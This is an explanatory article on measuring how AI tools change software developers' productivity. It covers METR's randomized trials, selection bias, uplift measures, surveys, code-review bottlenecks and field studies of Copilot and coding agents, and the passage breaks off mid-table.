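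Developers were told to report only active time, but their reported times probably include short waits for the AI. On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length. That agreement also makes it unlikely that self-reporting errors produced the slowdown.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Real issues vary in difficulty, and a coin flip can give one group harder issues by chance. By the developers' own forecasts, the AI issues would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, and the no-AI issues 106. Becker and colleagues used a regression to adjust for this:

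log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. The term AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the baseline, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient δ describes how actual times scale with the forecasts. If δ is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long.

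The remaining coefficient, β, compares AI and no-AI issues with the same forecast. As in the Google trial, the percentage change in time is S = exp(β) − 1. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI, so the result could not have influenced the forecasts.

A β of about 0.17 gives the headline result of +19%. Without any adjustment, average times were 34% longer with AI. The researchers attribute the difference to the AI issues being harder, but that explains only part of it. The forecast for the AI issues was 116 minutes, only 9% above the 106 minutes for the others, and adjusting for that still leaves a slowdown of 22%. The remaining gap between 22% and 19% probably comes from using logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very long issues.

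The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. All 246 issues came from 16 people, and resampling developers as well as issues to account for this gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts so close to zero, the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is fairly good but not overwhelming. The estimates also vary by developer, with about three-quarters of them slowed down by AI.

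### Perceived and measured speed

The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table converts each answer into minutes for an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
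| Measured | 119 |

The evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because even if the true effect were zero, the developers would have been wrong to think that AI had cut their time by 20%. In a note on how it presented the study, METR says it considered leading with the developers' overestimate, which it also thought more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. It put the slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement and did not want to choose which result to publicize based on its own expectations about AI.

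The mistaken belief may also have helped cause the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so developers who could tell when it wasted time would have stopped using it, and AI would not have slowed them down. But in the labelled recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of the issues where it was allowed.

The developers were better at comparing one issue with another. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. AI did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected smaller savings. They had some idea of where AI would help most, but far overestimated how much time it would save overall.

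Lower effort may explain part of the error. Some developers told the researchers that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. People might reasonably accept a slower tool that tires them less, but they may also think the work took less time because it felt easier. Developers gave their overall estimate in an exit survey, so it also depended on memory. These findings don't show how far people misjudge the effects of late-2026 agents, but they are a reason for caution about self-reported gains, including those in METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers.

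### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, and had 84 hours left after removing faulty recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. An issue that took 119 minutes would therefore include about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing and cleanup.

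Without the time spent waiting for the AI, the slowdown would still have been about 14%. Developers could therefore have gained little in early 2025 by working on something else while the AI ran, though doing so can double their output when an agent takes 15 minutes. However, the labellers started with the shorter recordings, so they may have missed some of the longer waits.

After the study came out, one participant wrote publicly about a habit of opening social media while a prompt was running and staying there long after the answer arrived, though less so during the trial. The recordings show slightly more idle time on AI issues, which fits this account. The developer had also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of coding style. Standing instructions to the AI could have prevented many of them.

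Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The five were over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output and the AI's lack of undocumented knowledge.

AI slowed developers down more on kinds of work they already knew well, because an expert has less to gain from help. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better there.

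The AI's output was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand. This was partly because the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, but an AI model has only the code to work from.

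This part of the study is much weaker than the main comparison. The researchers warn that they had too little data to test so many subgroups, and one result shows how fragile such findings can be. Developers with up to 50 hours of Cursor experience showed no sign of improvement, but the single developer with more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, another participant corrected their reported experience before the study to over 100 hours. Adding that person's issues brought the estimated effect of AI for experienced users to about zero.

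Taking part in the experiment may have changed how people worked. Several developers said it sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. The researchers list this among the unclear causes of the slowdown, although one of their charts shows a larger slowdown among people who were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible.

Developers may also have done more on the AI issues. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, part of the 19% slowdown came from producing more. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their issues were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

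### What real tasks changed

Using real issues fixed several weaknesses of the web server and Google trials. The developers knew the code, and their projects needed the work. The code had to satisfy a reviewer at a project with high standards, not just pass a set of tests. If AI had produced worse code that reviewers sent back, the developers' recorded times would have included at least some of the time spent fixing it. They spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections with AI and 9 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

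The trial still left out other parts of the job. Developers had to choose issues that would take up to two hours or break larger ones into pieces, and one described the result as the usual work but "sampled from the small end". The trial also did not cover design discussions or time spent reviewing other people's code, so any extra time a reviewer spent on an AI-assisted change would not have counted.

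These omissions could shift the result in either direction. Short, well-defined issues are easier for AI, which should make it look more useful than it is in longer work. But they are also easier for an expert who has known the project for five years, which leaves AI less room to help.

It is also hard to know how far the result extends beyond these 16 people. An independent reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run, with different developers, projects and methods:

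measured effect = average effect across trials + this trial's departure from that average + chance error

A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis uses typical figures for that variation from collections of medical and economic trials. Its best estimates of the average effect are still 10% to 20% more time with AI, but the probability of an average slowdown is only 66% to 79%. One version of the model gives a 95% range for the average effect from 55% less time to 193% more.

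These figures depend heavily on the variation borrowed from drug trials, and nobody knows whether programming trials vary as much. The reanalysis hardly changes the estimate for METR's own participants, but their slowdown is weak evidence about whether AI slowed down programmers elsewhere, even in early 2025.

Becker and colleagues likewise caution that their evidence does not rule out that AI speeds up most developers, that better use of the same tools could help, or that future models would speed up the developers in their study. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for some of these projects by themselves, but usually left out important documentation or tests.

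### The late-2025 trial

For the second trial, ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects than before, and had a median of ten years' experience. As in the first trial, they described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. By then, more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

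| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speed with AI | 0.84 times | 1.22 times | 1.04 times |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes that AI saved time. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to people citing the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The figure covers only ten developers, and METR doesn't present it as proof. Even if it were exact, 18% less time per task would mean 22% more tasks per hour.

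The change between the two trials is more suggestive. The ratio of time with AI to time without was 1.19 for all developers in the first trial and 0.82 for those who returned for the second, a fall of 31%. If the two estimates are independent, a rough 95% interval for the fall is 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because six of the original developers did not return and the choice of tasks may have changed.

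Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and less mature, so AI should have helped them more, given the first trial's findings on familiarity and project size. The new recruits saved less time than the returning developers, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR thinks the main problem was that the trial was least likely to include the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. This was much less of a problem in early 2025. Nobody objected to the condition during recruitment then, though one participant later said it would make them unlikely to join again.

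Lower pay probably made it worse. The first trial paid $150 an hour and the second $50. If a developer values their time at $100 an hour and expects a task to take three extra hours without AI, the first rate more than covers those hours, but the second leaves the developer $150 short. Developers who expect AI to save them the most time lose the most at the lower rate, so a pay cut would drive them away first.

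In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Withholding one task can change the result. Suppose a developer has ten ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task like the 20-hour issue.

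| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary tasks | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| The withheld task | 20 | 2 | −90% |
| All eleven tasks | 40 | 21 | −48% |

If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of about 5%, although AI cuts the whole workload nearly in half. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer leaves out the other work before tasks are assigned. A larger trial would only measure the 5% more precisely, since that is the correct figure for the tasks submitted.

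The size of the bias also depends on how researchers average the tasks. A regression on log time gives each task's proportional change equal weight, however long the task is. With all eleven tasks included, the estimated saving would be about 23%, compared with 48% for total hours. Withholding the long task would therefore distort an estimate of total hours saved more than an estimate like METR's.

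The tasks developers withheld probably had larger time savings from AI than the rest, though perhaps not as large as the developers believed. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them overall, but they did predict which issues it would do relatively well on.

The first trial may have had some of the same bias. The participant who wrote about it publicly had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This developer also left out large, open-ended work on new features, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to describe as a well-defined issue. Other participants told the researchers that their issues were completely standard, but their lists could still have left out some kinds of work. If many participants chose tasks this way, the 19% slowdown overstates how badly AI did across their normal work.

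### Unfinished tasks and uncertain times

Some distortions arose after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. In the first trial, developers left nearly equal numbers of issues unfinished, seven where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed.

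If developers give up on hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the average completion time without AI falls and AI looks slower than it is, as in the earlier three-task example. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't fix this when a task turns out harder than the developer expected.

Recorded times were also less reliable than in early 2025, because developers who worked on more than one task at once could count the same minutes twice or forget to count some.

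The finished work wasn't always comparable either. Some developers reported that their code quality, or how much documentation and testing they added, differed depending on whether they had AI. The measured time saving overstates the benefit of AI if they wrote fewer tests with it, and understates the benefit if they wrote more. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

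### How much did the effect vary?

The second trial's data are public, so others can look for signs of what the missing tasks might have shown. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found that, across all developers, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%.

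TFD, a blogger, then roughly adjusted for selection. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. The calculation shows that selection could plausibly hide a much larger effect, but it doesn't estimate its size. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger contrast, and gave no confidence intervals.

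The assumption about missing tasks could be wrong in either direction. METR found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, so the share of tasks missing was probably well below half. But the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. If some were like the issue that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, even the best results among the submitted tasks would be a poor guide to them.

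### What METR concludes

METR believes its late-2025 figures are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. This is reasonable, because the largest known problems all make AI look less useful than it was. But it isn't guaranteed, since differences in quality and errors in recorded time could make AI look more useful. The selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

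METR also thinks AI tools probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this largely on conversations with participants and describes the trial data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Developers' self-reports were badly wrong in the first trial, so they can't establish the size either. It is easier to believe that the benefit grew, because the participants' accounts, the shift among returning developers and the rapid improvement of the tools all support this.

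None of the research notes listed in METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 reports another comparison of developers with and without AI, and METR's eight-hour pilot later that month gave AI to every participant. METR is redesigning its experiments because developers are likely to become more reluctant to work without AI as the tools improve.

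## When AI changes which tasks get done

Experiments with a fixed task list compare how long the same work takes with and without AI. Outside an experiment, if AI cuts the time for one kind of work to a tenth, developers may do more of it, start jobs they used to put off, or neglect something else. This shift towards work that AI has made faster is called task substitution. Fixed-list experiments can't measure it because both groups have to do the same tasks.

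A fixed list of tasks also misses work that people stop doing. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about working with its Claude models, and one said that junior colleagues now came with questions less often. Answering those questions had been part of the job, but an experimenter would rarely list it as a task.

Letting developers choose their own tasks solves only part of the problem. Some developers in METR's trials withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the submitted lists probably fell somewhere between the work developers would choose with AI and the work they would choose without it.

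### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of how much AI raises productivity. Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day if AI were not available. New tasks are those the same person does once AI is available, including any they still do without using it.

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

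uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

METR's example is an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four on pull requests. Each document and each pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and so finishes eight pull requests a day instead of four, and still four documents. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests).

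| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 4 + 2 = 6 hours | 8/6 = 1.33, or +33% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) = 4 | √(4 × 8) = 5.66 | 5.66/4 = 1.41, or +41% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 4 + 8 = 12 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 12/8 = 1.50, or +50% |

With this value formula, splitting the day equally between documents and pull requests is always best, no matter how quickly the developer completes pull requests. For instance, five hours on documents and three on pull requests would give √(5 × 6) = 5.48, less than the 5.66 from an equal split.

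The measures differ much more when AI has a larger effect. In the second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, so four hours of work on pull requests produce 0.8 without AI and four with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 pull requests) | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours | 8/4.8 = 1.67, or +67% |
| Value | √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 | √(4 × 4) = 4 | 4/1.79 = 2.24, or +124% |
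| New tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 4 + 20 = 24 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 24/8 = 3, or +200% |

An experimenter who timed the old tasks would find only slightly more than half of the gain in value, and one who used a log of the new tasks would overstate the gain by more than half. If AI made pull requests 20 times faster, the uplift would be 1.9 on the old tasks, 4.5 in value and 10.5 on the new tasks. The uplift on the old tasks can never exceed 2, because the documents still take half of the original day (an example of Amdahl's law), while the uplift on the new tasks has no limit.

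### Why the measures normally rank in this order

In the first example, AI lets the engineer finish what used to be eight hours of work in six. Keeping the same mix of tasks for the full eight hours would produce a third more of everything, and so a third more value. If the engineer chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least a third.

The upper limit follows from the engineer's choice of tasks before AI. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours by hand, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of each kind, for two-thirds of the new value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least that much. The new value is therefore at most 1.5 times the old value, the same as the uplift on the new tasks.

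Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*. They assume that doubling every task doubles the value, that people divide their time to produce as much value as possible, and that people judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. The result comes from the economics of price indices. When fish becomes cheaper, for example, last year's shopping list understates how much a shopper gains, because the shopper can now buy more fish.

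These assumptions can fail. METR notes that people act on their own estimate of how much AI helps, which may be wrong, and that they may use a tool now to learn it for later. Employers also struggle to motivate people to maximise value. Any of these could change the order. The table shows what happens if the engineer in the first example divides the day badly after getting AI.

| Hours with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
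|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on documents, 4 on pull requests | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 1 on documents, 7 on pull requests | +33% | −6% | +88% |
| 6 on documents, 2 on pull requests | +33% | +22% | +25% |

In the second row, the engineer neglects documents to produce 14 pull requests. A log of the new tasks shows a large time saving even though the day's work is worth less than before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, suggests that writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be, so people may spend more time on it than it is worth. This could be one reason the engineer neglects documents. In the third row, where the engineer neglects pull requests, the uplift in value is the smallest of the three and the uplift on old tasks is the largest.

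The measures also depend on where one task ends and another begins. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They used an old standard list of occupational tasks, which on its own should make the estimate too low. But they also applied the fivefold speedup from actual Claude conversations to whole categories of work, which METR thinks probably makes the estimate too high. People bring Claude the jobs it does well, such as translating a single paragraph, while other jobs in the same category may gain much less. "Debugging" is just as broad a category, and a developer may use an agent only for the bugs it handles well.

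### How easily one task replaces another

The gap between the measures depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is zero if the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and large if one can easily replace the other. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the gain when AI makes a share s of a person's work g times faster:

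uplift in value = ((1 − s) + s × g^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

When ε is 1, as in METR's examples, this becomes g^s, where s must be the share of time the work took before AI. The table shows the true gain when AI makes some work five times faster and that work takes 10% of a person's time, either before or after AI arrived.

| | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (ε = 0) | +8.7% | +40% |
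| Time shares stay the same (ε = 1) | +17.5% | +17.5% |
| Easy to substitute (ε = 2) | +40% | +8.7% |

The two columns differ because people reallocate their time. If tasks are easy to substitute, work that now takes 10% of the day took only about 2% before AI, so speeding it up brought little benefit. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, the same work used to take 36% of the day, and the saving is large. A survey of how developers currently spend their time can't distinguish these cases. Cunningham guesses that people mostly use AI for tasks that substitute for other work, such as extra fact-checking and charts.

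### Cadillac tasks

METR uses "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it faster, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's analogy of a Cadillac, a luxury car, that now costs the same as a Toyota. A buyer who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but gains less than the full difference between the old prices.

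Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by hours saved, his output nearly doubles, to about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before ChatGPT, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 1, the value of his work rises by only about 5%. The reviews take about 1% of his day and become 96 times faster, which multiplies the value of his work by 96^(5/480), or about 1.05.

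One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had already reduced the work, but not enough for him to bother, so the time an app would have taken with those tools is an upper limit on its value to him. If it would have taken, say, ten hours and he still didn't build it, he valued it at less than ten hours of his time. He did not gain months of value from the app, even though writing it by hand might have taken that long.

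If people choose sensibly, a Cadillac task is also worth at least as much as the work they could have done in the same time. Kwa lists some barely useful code that METR staff would not write by hand, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a web page for watching long agent runs. Most staff get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code. Someone who spends an hour on it instead of on ordinary work presumably thinks it is worth at least an hour of that work, even if it would have taken 25 hours by hand.

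### Valuable work that was never on the list

People may also have left a task undone because it would have taken too long, even though it was very valuable. In a hypothetical example, a developer can use AI to build a dashboard or to fix an obscure bug that has been driving customers away. Either task would take 20 hours by hand and takes two with AI.

| | Dashboard | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 20 hours | 20 hours |
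| Time with AI | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Value, in hours of ordinary work | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Gain measured on the old tasks | none | none |
| Gain measured on the new tasks | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Actual gain | 1 hour | 13 hours |

Without AI, the developer would rightly do neither task, since each would take more effort than it is worth. A trial using the old task list therefore misses the gains from both, and a log of the new tasks makes those gains look equal. Only someone who knows what the results are worth can tell the nice-to-have "Cadillac" task from the important one.

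Some developers describe using AI to do work that had been out of reach. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey that asked JetBrains employees what coding agents had enabled them to do in the past month. One had solved a programming-language problem that would otherwise have taken weeks, so the team "would never have picked it up". Another had fixed a bug in a system they knew nothing about. Many of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues described similar work.

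If a person lacks the skill for a task, there may be no meaningful estimate of how long it would take them without AI. One Anthropic engineer who normally works on servers built a complex user interface with Claude and doubted they could have done it alone. If they couldn't have, the uplift on this new task would be infinite, but that would not show how useful the interface was. What a specialist would have charged, or what the product would have lost without the interface, would be more informative.

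### How much AI-assisted work is new?

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and on average they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included dashboards and exploratory work, but also documentation and tests, which can be valuable. Fixes for minor annoyances that people would normally put off made up 8.6% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code records.

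The 27% is imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers to this question, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the result would have been 10% even if nobody had done any new work. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which makes the tool.

In METR's transcript study (2026), one staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. If they were worthless, a time savings factor of 4 would fall to 2.1. Assuming they were worthless is too harsh, because the person chose to do them. Eight pull requests are also too few to generalise from. Epoch AI similarly treats its estimates of time saved for OpenAI's Codex engineers as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have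 built less or built it differently.

At JetBrains, people were asked about work they would not have done without agents. Work that agents had enabled was described in 44 answers, and only one respondent said it would have happened anyway. Because the question asked specifically for such work, the answers don't show how common it is. When asked what value their week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". They could name more than one kind of value, and some of the experiments may prove valuable later.

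Kwa tries to use the amount of code to estimate the gain in value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI didn't speed up their other work, and ε is 1, then the value of their output rose by a factor of √8, or 2.8. But AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, which is a very rough estimate, the increase in code falls from a factor of 8 to 4.4, and the gain in value falls to a factor of 2.1.

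Discounting barely useful code further would lower the estimate, and any help from AI with other work would raise it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, an assumption that fails if they write code for fun.

Cunningham suggests testing for substitution more directly by asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or by adding an artificial delay to each task. If people stop requesting charts when each one takes an extra five minutes, the charts were worth little to them.

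### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI across three differently worded questions.

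One value question asked respondents how many months they would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. On one version of the value question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast).

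METR's theory predicts that speed gains will exceed value gains if people have moved towards the work that AI speeds up most. In the second worked example, an uplift of 3 on new tasks corresponds to a value uplift of 2.24, slightly above the survey's range. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. An academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand could report a speed gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website hardly matters and AI has changed nothing else.

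The speed question is hard to interpret, however, because respondents could have been thinking of either their old tasks or their new ones. They also gave different answers to two value questions that should have had nearly the same answer, so they were probably unsure what they were estimating.

METR used a convenience sample, recruiting people through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff and their contacts, and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey about it, so the medians don't describe technical workers in general.

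The answers may also be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect and were more careful. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two value questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of agents' abilities, and it had too little information on another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

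The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a sizeable gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR had an AI model estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value they create at work, so what they would pay for a tool is a poor guide to what it is worth to their employer.

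## From finished code to released software

Suppose a developer at an online shop has written the code for gift vouchers, and it passes every test. A timed trial would end here. But a colleague still has to review the change, and the developer has to merge it with changes that others made in the meantime. Somebody then tests the whole site, the team releases the new version, and customers decide whether to buy vouchers. Two years later, another developer may have to rewrite part of the code because the tax rules have changed. AI that speeds up coding can leave these later steps as slow as before, or make them slower.

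### The queue for review

Say the shop's reviewers can get through 10 changes a day and developers submit 8. Changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms from time to time. In the simplest model of such a queue,

average days from submission to the end of review = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − changes submitted per day)

That average is half a day here. If AI raises submissions by 19%, to 9.5 a day, the average quadruples to two days. At 12 a day, reviewers fall behind by two changes every day, so 40 are waiting after 20 working days. Developers then write 50% more changes than they did without AI, but the shop merges only 25% more, because reviewers can't review more than 10 a day.

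Reviewers can keep up by reading less carefully. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier research that links time pressure to hasty reviews, missed defects and unreviewed changes. Large changes also take longer to review, so AI can lengthen the review queue by making changes larger as well as more numerous.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from 2025 that suggest both have happened. They come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154% larger, which implies about five times as much changed code. But they completed only 21% more tasks, while review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. Teams that take up AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, so AI may not have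 caused all of this. However, Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews after firms adopted agents.

Reviewers still reported the problem in late 2026. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said they had more pull requests to review. About 61% said that low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were at least a minor problem, and 26% called them a major one. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, writes that coding there became so fast that review and integration became the bottleneck.

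AI can review code too, but it isn't clear how much this helps. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) looked for a link between developers' use of AI in reviews and their difficulty with the volume of reviews. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes this difficulty, but they don't show that it is useless either. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, and only 1% of respondents had no experience of it, which left almost nobody for comparison.

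Review time is also getting harder to interpret. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports anecdotes of developers approving a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. If that is common, review times will fall without anyone having looked at the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that AI comments can also make a review look more thorough than it was.

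### Counting pull requests in 2022 and 2023

The largest field experiments on AI coding tools used pull requests as their main measure of output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot before the others. The developers did their ordinary jobs during the trials, including the meetings, reviews and other work that a two-hour session leaves out.

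About 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool, so the researchers estimated its effect on those who took it up because they had access. These developers completed 26% more tasks a week, measured as pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture also abandoned a second experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was 39% fewer pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

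The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of successful builds, which turn code into a program that can run, fell by 17%.

These trials tested an early version of Copilot, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Their measure, the number of pull requests, is still in use, although developers can raise it by splitting the same changes into more pull requests. Commits, the smaller sets of changes that developers save as they work, rose by only 14% in the trials. Splitting would produce this pattern, because it raises the number of pull requests more than the number of commits. But the estimates for pull requests and commits each have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

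Engineers are more tempted to split their work into extra pull requests when managers count them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merges.

### Commits, projects and releases

A release is a packaged version of a program, with a version number and a list of what has changed. It is much closer to something people can use than a commit is. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how AI affects each stage from lines of code to releases. It combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's private records of who used Copilot.

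The study compared three kinds of tool. The autocomplete tool was the 2022 version of Copilot. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, work while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

Developers in the study chose their own tools, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. They matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. Someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025 might be matched with a developer from June 2024. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison, because many were already using AI without leaving any public trace.

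The match also had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day. People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, and without this condition that extra coding would look like an effect of AI. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, measured against each developer's earlier average.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
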